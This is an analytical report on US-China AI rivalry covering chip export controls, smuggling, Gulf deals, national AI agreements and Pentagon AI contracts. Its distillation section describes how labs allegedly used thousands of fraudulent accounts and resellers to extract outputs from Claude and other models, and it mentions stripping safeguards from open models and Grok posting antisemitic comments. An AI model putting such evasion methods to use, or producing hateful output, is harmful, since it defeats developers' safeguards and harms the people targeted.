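Chinese chips have gained ground, as Huang said they would. James concludes that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the market. Huawei has opened the development of its chip software to outsiders, which could weaken one of Nvidia's main advantages. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that many everyday AI tasks "don't need high-end chips at all," though he concedes that training the largest models requires them (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). Anthropic suspects that officials and state media who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy, and it's reasonable to discount such statements.

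Huawei could win every Chinese customer who can't buy from Nvidia and still make only a small fraction of Nvidia's output, so a larger market share wouldn't necessarily mean that China has enough compute. The Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of American chips "huge" also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. He has an interest in getting the chips, but his reasoning is sound if Huawei can sell everything it makes, because Nvidia's sales would then give China more compute without taking customers from Huawei.

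Huang's case for selling chips to China is that the sales would keep it dependent on American technology. The Chinese government blocked most H200 sales to avoid that dependence, which is a serious problem for his argument. Nvidia can reply that the 2022 export controls made Beijing wary of relying on American technology. That may be partly true, but Beijing has remained wary since sales were allowed to resume.

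Beijing's refusal is also awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei forecasts that compute will decide the balance of power within two or three years. A government that believed this would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in warehouses. Either Beijing doesn't share the forecast or it thinks independence from American chips is worth the delay.

On balance, Anthropic has the better evidence about the next few years, because Chinese labs are short of compute and have acknowledged it. Huang's longer-term prediction is still plausible.

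### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies can also get American chips without a license. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. They allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia as the official buyer and set up dummy servers there for inspectors to find. Anthropic cites the case as evidence that evasion of the export controls is an "open secret."

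If the charges are true, one group diverted $2.5 billion worth of hardware, more than twice the $1 billion worth that Amodei thought smugglers could hide. That is still only about 2 percent of what Nvidia's data center business earned in a single quarter of 2026. Smuggling on that scale could equip a leading Chinese lab, but not a whole industry. Even one well-equipped lab would matter in the race to build leading models, and American officials and journalists have reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

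Chinese companies can rent American chips abroad more easily than they can smuggle them into China. For example, a company can train a model over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data center. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Anthropic complained about the practice in May 2026, saying the law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

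Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million on the government's measure of processing power, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one. Centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

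The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The exception simplifies enforcement and gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule includes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, so companies may face trouble over old contracts as well as new ones.

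The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen such a thing. The wording suggests that other parts of the administration had overruled BIS, which was reportedly hurrying H200 approvals.

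Anthropic had asked for this change six months earlier and got most of what it wanted. That alone is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the rule, because members of Congress had sought limits on remote access for years. The timing suggests another cause, since the government released the rule three days after Huang resigned.

### Huang's resignation and the bills in Congress

Revell, Kazin and Betz (2026) report in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* that Huang left on November 12 during an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that says it takes its duty to comply with American export law "extremely seriously," according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Zhang (2026) reported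 in the Global Times article *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* that Chinese experts called the spying allegations politically charged and unsubstantiated. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent demanded to know whether Nvidia had knowingly helped restricted chips reach China.

Nvidia's board created a standing committee on national security and export controls, and its compliance staff now report to it. Harvey Jones, the new chairman, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Whether or not the allegations are true, Nvidia lost its most effective advocate just as Congress was deciding on three bills it had reason to fear:

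- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require ways of checking where exported chips are, to make smuggling harder.
- **The Match Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

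In July, lawmakers moved to put all three bills into the annual defense bill, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported at the time. The scandal therefore helps explain the bills' speed but not why they exist. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, endorsed the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). After a hearing on Huang, lawmakers of both parties criticized him again and questioned whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed export law, which increased support for the package, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

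By December 8 the House's version of the defense bill included the three bills, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, had urged Congress to leave the three bills out, arguing that the country could protect its technology without harming its chip industry.

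As Faisal describes it, the Overwatch Act would turn Trump's refusal to sell Blackwell chips to China into law but would not reverse the earlier concession on the H200, which would remain subject to case-by-case licensing.

### How distillation works, and who accuses whom

Chinese labs can also benefit from American compute by learning from the models that American companies trained with it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This gives the developer worked examples that would otherwise have taken a great deal of compute or expert labor to produce, though not the stronger model's parameters.

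AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but their terms of service forbid customers from distilling the models to build a competitor. A lab that does so anyway has to hide its identity, usually by using thousands of accounts and a network of resellers to make its requests look like ordinary traffic from unrelated customers.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that people connected with DeepSeek had used intermediaries to get around its restrictions. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out Gemini's reasoning, but did not name a Chinese company. Anthropic, also that month, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot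 for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, for about 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total.

It is hard to say how much the labs gained. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they would total 16 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on about 15.5 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. Worked solutions are much more useful per token than ordinary web text, because developers use them late in training to teach skills such as coding. They could help a lab catch up on those skills, but they can't replace the compute it needs for the rest of training. Anthropic partly agrees, arguing that tighter chip controls would also make distillation less effective.

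DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025. In its *Nature* paper on R1, it denied deliberately copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages containing text written by other AI systems. That is a reasonable answer about R1, but it doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic described a few months later. Some people in China have been more open about distillation. According to Anthropic, an article in a state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher said labs use it to avoid building their own data pipelines.

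The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took up the companies' complaint in a spring 2026 memo, accusing mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It said the government would share information with American developers and look for ways to hold those responsible to account. Chinese officials rejected the accusation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then unanimously approved a bill against such distillation.

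This is one of the clearer cases of company influence, because officials relied on the developers for much of the evidence. Only OpenAI can see who is using its models, for example, so officials depend on what it reports and outsiders can't easily check the numbers. The House chairmen's November report says federal investigations also found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. That supports the general accusation but doesn't confirm Anthropic's count.

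The companies' legal position is weaker than words like "theft" suggest. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which would be unnecessary if the law were already clear. OpenAI's complaint is also in tension with its argument that developers may train on copyrighted books and articles without permission. Developers generally didn't need fake accounts to get those works, but writers whose books OpenAI used may not find that difference persuasive.

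### Chinese models inside American companies

Washington has tried to keep American technology out of China, but Chinese models have been spreading through American business. The joint House report of November 2026 gave Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. It followed a seven-month investigation by the Homeland Security and China committees, chaired by the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The press release was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). A year earlier, Lutnick had used the word "addicted" to describe the effect he hoped American chips would have on China.

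Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on servers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company used Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

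The chairmen warn that Chinese models could be harder to remove than Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to replace. Companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Some new licenses from Chinese developers require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

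The chairmen's other concern is hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite a wave of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

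These are good reasons to worry about the release of such models, but they have little bearing on whether Airbnb should use one, because a criminal can download Zhipu's model whatever American companies are allowed to do. The better argument against business use is that a model may have hidden flaws or biases that ordinary tests miss. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that this risk grows as the models improve.

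The chairmen would start by building an American alternative to Chinese models. They want companies and agencies to know which models they are running. They also want more sharing of threat information, penalties for illicit distillation, and lasting rules agreed with allies. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

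A limited ban like this is easier to defend than a general one, because a contractor with access to military plans has more to lose from a hidden flaw than a company that books holiday rentals. For most businesses, a free model running on their own servers saves money, keeps customer data in house and avoids dependence on a single supplier. A general ban would take away those benefits and push many businesses toward OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which charge for access to closed models. The committees consulted frontier developers during the investigation, and some of those developers would gain customers from a ban. That is a reason to ask for evidence from people who don't sell a competing model, though it doesn't make the warnings wrong.

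The chairmen acknowledge that there is no cheap American alternative, which supports part of this objection. Other Republicans want to fill the gap. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back low-cost American models. If those efforts succeed, most companies will have little reason to choose Qwen. Until then, a wider ban would mainly hurt the businesses that use Chinese models, along with their customers.

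## Selling American AI to allied and Gulf governments

The House chairmen worried that American companies were building on Chinese AI. American developers and officials have a similar worry about other countries, which they want to build on American AI instead. The AI Action Plan made this goal official policy by calling for exports of chips, models and software as a package.

China is strong in AI models but weak in chips. Huawei can't make enough AI chips for China, so it can't equip many other countries soon. But anyone can download Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and a foreign government can run them on Nvidia chips in its own data center. Selling a country American chips therefore doesn't ensure that it will use American models.

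### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI launched its program for foreign governments in May 2025, the day before Altman testified at a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI race." OpenAI (2025) offered to help partner countries build data centers at home, to give their citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and to put money into a joint fund for local start-ups. Each country would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI wanted to start with ten such projects.

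Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained the urgency in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) by saying the world would soon have to choose between "democratic AI" and autocratic AI. A month later, OpenAI (2025) named China as the country advancing autocratic AI.

OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect democratic principles. Its examples were people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, a competitive market, and preventing governments from using AI "to amass control." But in a paper on the program's security, OpenAI set itself the goal of promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI." That phrase makes it easy to confuse where a model comes from with how its buyer will use it. A French model could also meet OpenAI's definition, and an American company can sell to a government that violates every one of those principles.

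The agreements that followed vary widely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, and that OpenAI has courted Canada for data centers. Chile's science ministry signed a non-binding memorandum in November to explore using AI in its paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring start-ups. It commits nobody to buy or invest anything. OpenAI says a US Commerce Department export program, in which it is an "anchor partner," supports the Chilean partnership, so the US government is now helping the company find customers.

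Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has gone further. Altman signed four agreements there in November, covering government, investment and energy, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). One is a pilot in which OpenAI's models check permit applications against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports, while officials make the final decisions. Another is a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools.

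### The data center campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a much larger project in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest outside the United States, that could serve customers across much of Asia, Africa and Europe. Its builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

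The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

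The campus is far from complete. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on December 8, 2026, that the developer had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the buildings were entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation.

OpenAI launched its program only eight days before the two presidents unveiled the campus, so the program probably did not cause the deal. OpenAI may have helped shape the project in private, but both governments had their own reasons for pursuing it. The UAE wanted chips and an economy less dependent on oil, while Washington wanted Emirati investment and wanted the UAE to break with China.

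Supporters of the deal can argue that the UAE has the money and energy to build data centers whatever Washington decides, so the United States should make sure those data centers use American technology. American companies will help run the campus, and Washington can threaten to withhold later chip shipments if the UAE breaks its promises. Jensen Huang made a similar argument for selling chips to China, but it works better for the UAE because Beijing rejected dependence on American chips, while the UAE accepted it and made promises in return.

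China couldn't have supplied a comparable campus in 2025, which weakens this defense. Huawei made too few chips to fill 5 gigawatts of data centers, so Washington could probably have asked the UAE for more in return. The defense is stronger over a decade, because a customer as rich as Abu Dhabi, if turned away, could help pay for the growth of China's chip industry.

One objection is that China could obtain the chips or use them remotely. The Commerce Department said the UAE would take stringent measures against diversion, and that the two governments would tighten checks on customers' identities. It also said the compute was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. These measures should make it hard to smuggle large numbers of chips out of the campus. Remote access is harder to police because a Chinese company could rent compute through a front company.

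The roughly 760 H200s that would trigger the November 2026 chip rule draw about 1 megawatt, including servers and cooling, which is about 0.5% of the capacity of the first two buildings. Inspectors would therefore have to notice a small customer. A leak of that size wouldn't change the balance between the US and China, though one 50 times larger could matter to a single Chinese lab.

The more basic objection is that the deal strengthens an autocracy. The UAE has no political parties or free press, and the State Department's human rights report for 2024 cites credible reports of disappearances and arbitrary detention. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) collects evidence linking G42 to surveillance. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through a messaging app called ToTok, which a researcher at the University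 of Toronto's Citizen Lab later traced to G42. A former G42 engineer told Wired that AI had scanned all of the app's messages and calls for suspicious activity.

The announced safeguards cover who gets the chips and the compute, so they wouldn't stop an approved Emirati customer from using American models to monitor dissidents. Amodei has warned about almost exactly this use of AI. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. Agencies can use these models for harmless work, such as searching regulations or checking food permits, but they can also use them to search citizens' messages. OpenAI could forbid this in its usage policy, but to enforce the ban it would have to detect violations and be willing to lose a very large customer.

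War has also put the data centers at physical risk. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE planned to spread the later phases across the country, add air defenses and put some facilities underground, perhaps storing military data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the United States comes to rely on compute in the Gulf, it will have to defend the data centers or accept the risk of losing them.

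### Anthropic's Gulf investors

The Gulf states also provide capital. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In November 2026 regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026).

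Anthropic's position is the most awkward because Amodei has argued hardest that democracies must lead. In a 2025 internal message obtained by Wired, he told staff that taking Gulf money would enrich "dictators" and could give them some soft power over the company. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that Anthropic would gain "a very large benefit" from the capital. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he called a "Comms Headache." MGX then took part in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May.

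Amodei distinguished between accepting investment and building large training clusters in the Middle East. According to Wired, he still opposed the clusters because control over the AI supply chain could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. An investor with a small stake doesn't get chips or a model's parameters. The Intercept accepts that MGX's holding is probably small and its influence limited.

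The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the whole objection, because a company that expects to need more money has a reason to avoid offending a fund that might provide it. The Intercept also found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, though the records don't show what anyone used it for. Matthew Tokson, a law professor who generally agrees with Anthropic about chip controls, told The Intercept that the investment made the company's case against authoritarianism look more like a "cynical policy position" than sincere belief in democracy.

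Anthropic could reply that China is a much greater danger because it can challenge the United States militarily and the UAE can't. This position is coherent, and would also justify the campus if the campus weakened China. But the argument is about a rival power, so companies that rely on it shouldn't present their sales or fundraising as support for democracy.

### What Britain signed

Britain is an easier case, since it is a democracy and a close American ally. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with three frontier developers in 2025:

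- **Anthropic, February.** DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers online public services, security research and the supply chain for advanced AI.
- **OpenAI, July.** DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI across government, possibly including defense, and potential investment in data centers.
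- **Google DeepMind, December.** DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises scientists priority access to the company's research tools and gives the government's AI Security Institute priority access to its frontier models.

None of these promises is legally binding. The Google DeepMind memorandum runs for 36 months but creates no financial commitments, and the parties agreed that it would neither help nor hurt the company when it competes for contracts. The other two also leave future purchases open. Australia signed a similar statement of "shared understanding and intent" with Anthropic in April 2026 (Australian Government (2026)).

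A memorandum can still lead to work. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. The government can also use a company's models without a memorandum. It was already using GPT-4o to sort public responses to consultations when it announced the OpenAI agreement, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* notes that Britain remained free to choose Claude, but raises the concern that regulators who depend on a company's tools may favor that company in policy.

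Stargate UK shows that an announced project may not go ahead. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced the data center project during Trump's visit in September 2025. OpenAI shelved it in April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs, according to IT之家's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian investigation. That article and *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) both report that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site. People familiar with the project told the Guardian that the British government had rushed the companies into it because the government needed a big announcement for the visit.

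The wider US-UK technology deal, also an informal memorandum, included promoting exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models" (White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*). It has stalled too. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the deal has only partly revived and that the two governments still disagree over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Washington has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes.

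### France, Mistral and dependence on America

France has treated dependence on America as a risk in itself. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models. The agreement gives the armed forces and several affiliated research bodies access to Mistral's models and services, which run on French-controlled infrastructure. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders, so it doesn't show how much the military has bought.

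The case for sovereignty uses the same reasoning as the China argument, that dependence gives the supplier power. Howard Lutnick assumed this when he defended chip sales to China, as did the House chairmen when they warned about Chinese models. If they are right, France has reason to avoid relying on American models, especially when Washington is pressing its allies over taxes and online safety. An ally is much less likely than a rival to sabotage a model, but it can still raise the price, restrict access or attach conditions.

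Governments and companies use "sovereign" to mean different things. OpenAI for Countries promises sovereignty over data, which stays in the customer's country. That protects the data from some foreign access, but the customer would still lose the service if OpenAI withdrew the model. In its memorandum with OpenAI, Britain described sovereign AI mainly as taking an active part in research and development, which it can do while relying on an American supplier. The French military wants a model it can keep running without a foreign company's permission.

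To get this independence, France uses a developer with less compute than its American rivals. The independence is also incomplete, because Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips. Using a somewhat weaker model may be only a small disadvantage for office work and translation, but it could be a much larger one for cyber defense, where a few months' difference in ability can matter.

### Whether any Chinese supplier lost out

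There is no public evidence that the agreements with Britain, Chile, Malta or Australia displaced a Chinese supplier. The three British memoranda don't mention China. If France's choice of Mistral took business from anyone, it was more likely an American company than a Chinese one.

The UAE comes closest to showing that access to American chips can draw a country away from Chinese technology, but much of the change came before the 2025 deal. G42's chief executive told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its relations with American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April. American pressure therefore helped push out Chinese equipment, probably mainly because G42 wanted American chips. The pressure had less effect on models. In September 2025, four months after the American and Emirati presidents unveiled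 the planned AI campus, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

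## The Pentagon contracts of July 2025

American developers also had to decide whether to sell to the US military. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract because its employees objected. In 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each agreed to build AI prototypes for the armed forces.

### How the developers came to accept military work

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have AI pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war." That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons but said it would still help the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

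Google did not mention China when it explained the withdrawal, but its critics soon raised the subject. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2019 that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and military leaders have credited the project with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

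OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. It then removed those words but kept its ban on using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted simpler principles and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cyber defense project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It didn't mention China. By December 2024 it was working with Anduril, a weapons company, on defenses against drones. Altman said OpenAI supported American-led efforts to make sure AI upholds democratic values, and Anduril cited the race with China.

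Meta relied on the China argument most directly. In November 2024 it let American defense agencies and their contractors use Llama for military purposes, which its terms had previously barred. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. Meta also had a reason to stress its patriotism that week, because Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama. There was little money in the work yet. Fortune (2024) described most of the military's generative AI work that month as small projects and tests.

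Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI*, the statement that accompanied the change, cited a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the statement, warned about the hazards of an AI race in an interview Axios (2025) published ten days later, though that warning is compatible with wanting democracies to win the race. But democracies could lead in AI development without Google's help on weapons, so the statement explains Google's general ambition better than its decision to drop the promise.

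Anthropic had less of a reversal to explain. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the company had worked with the CIA since at least late 2023.

The companies have cited China and democracy more often over time in explaining their decisions, but other causes fit the timing at least as well. The models had become more useful to the military, and each company that lifted its ban made it harder for the others to keep theirs. The Pentagon had wanted Google's help since 2017, so it didn't need persuading. The China argument may have mattered more to the companies' own employees, who had stopped Google from doing this kind of work in 2018 and needed a reason to accept it.

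### What the four companies agreed to do

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows," in which an AI system carries out a series of steps with little supervision. CDAO quoted Doug Matty, who then ran the office, as saying that adopting AI helped the Pentagon to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries." He didn't name China. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) pointed out that the Pentagon didn't specify which missions the work would support.

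More detail emerged in September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release more than 400 pages of contract documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the documents. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The possible uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting."

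All four agreements also provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the companies data for testing their models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief officials on how well their models perform and what future models may do. They also forecast the risks of their own products and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google agreed to extra teaching, including seminars on responsible AI and briefings on how America's adversaries use AI.

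Company engineers took on more duties as the Pentagon amended the agreements. An amendment dated February 27, 2026, extended OpenAI's work to classified networks and provided for the company to place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its models. The engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations around the world.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her claim goes further than the released text, which doesn't show what any engineer worked on. Suppliers of complicated military equipment often send staff to help run it. But an engineer at an operational headquarters helps decide how officers use a model, so OpenAI has a larger role there than a company that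 only sells software licenses.

Goodfriend also pointed out that the contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas where the companies would refine their models, although OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly set limits on autonomous weapons. The phrase doesn't prove that either company broke its own limits, because it could cover an unarmed supply drone or a program that patches computers, and much depends on definitions that the public hasn't seen.

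The government blacked out large parts of the documents, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Later versions added items for the companies to deliver, but the redactions hide what those items are. The government also redacted the February amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may contain their oversight terms.

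### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In an updated version of OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates," according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The passage, which the government left readable, caused a dispute about whether it was ever in force.

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives. Military users may have a legitimate need for similar information. For example, an officer planning how to store ammunition has to know what might set it off, but a model built for the public could refuse to answer. A model that refused less often would be more useful to that officer.

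Refusals also help a developer enforce its limits. OpenAI told The Intercept that its tools refuse uses that cross the company's red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Refusals work even when nobody from the company is watching, which matters most on a secret network. If the Pentagon had obtained a model that almost never refused, OpenAI would have had to rely more on the contract's wording and on the people it had placed there.

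OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told Biddle that the company had rejected the clause, which the Pentagon had proposed in an early draft and agreed to remove. The Pentagon also denied that the final contract contained it. Several facts cast doubt on this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, OpenAI appears to accept a version of the agreement with the same number as the version containing the clause. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

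Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon had filed a draft and a final text under the same number and released the wrong one. The public can't check that without the signed text. (The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.) But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. Around the same time, it was demanding that suppliers accept any lawful use of their models, a demand that led to its break with Anthropic.

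### The money and the other benefits

The $200 million ceilings are small next to the companies' other income. Each agreement runs for two years, so OpenAI and Anthropic together could earn at most $200 million a year from theirs. By July 2026 the two companies' combined annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $100 billion by the writer Benjamin Todd's count, so the agreements could add up to about 0.2 percent of it at most. When the companies signed, the share would have been about 1.4 percent, based on press reports in mid-2025 that put their combined annualized revenue at roughly $14 billion.

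The Pentagon has probably spent far less than the ceilings. In the spring of 2026 Poulson found that it had obligated $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, or 1 percent of the maximum. OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense organization. The Pentagon may have obligated more since then, especially if the February amendments brought new orders. This is hard to check because the main public spending website leaves out agreements of this type, and the government now requires a login for the database that lists them.

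The companies had other reasons to sign, including credibility with other customers. xAI launched "Grok for Government," a set of products for federal, state and local agencies, on the day of the award, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. xAI badly needed the endorsement because Grok had recently posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler," and President Trump, who had fallen out with Musk, had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

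A prototype can also lead to a larger production contract without new competition. The companies learn what the military wants before it publishes a request, and their staff get to know the officials who will write it. OpenAI already had a military connection through Paul Nakasone, a board member and retired general who used to lead Cyber Command. Poulson asked what OpenAI had done to avoid a conflict of interest over the training contract and got no reply, though he presents no evidence that Nakasone had any part in the contract.

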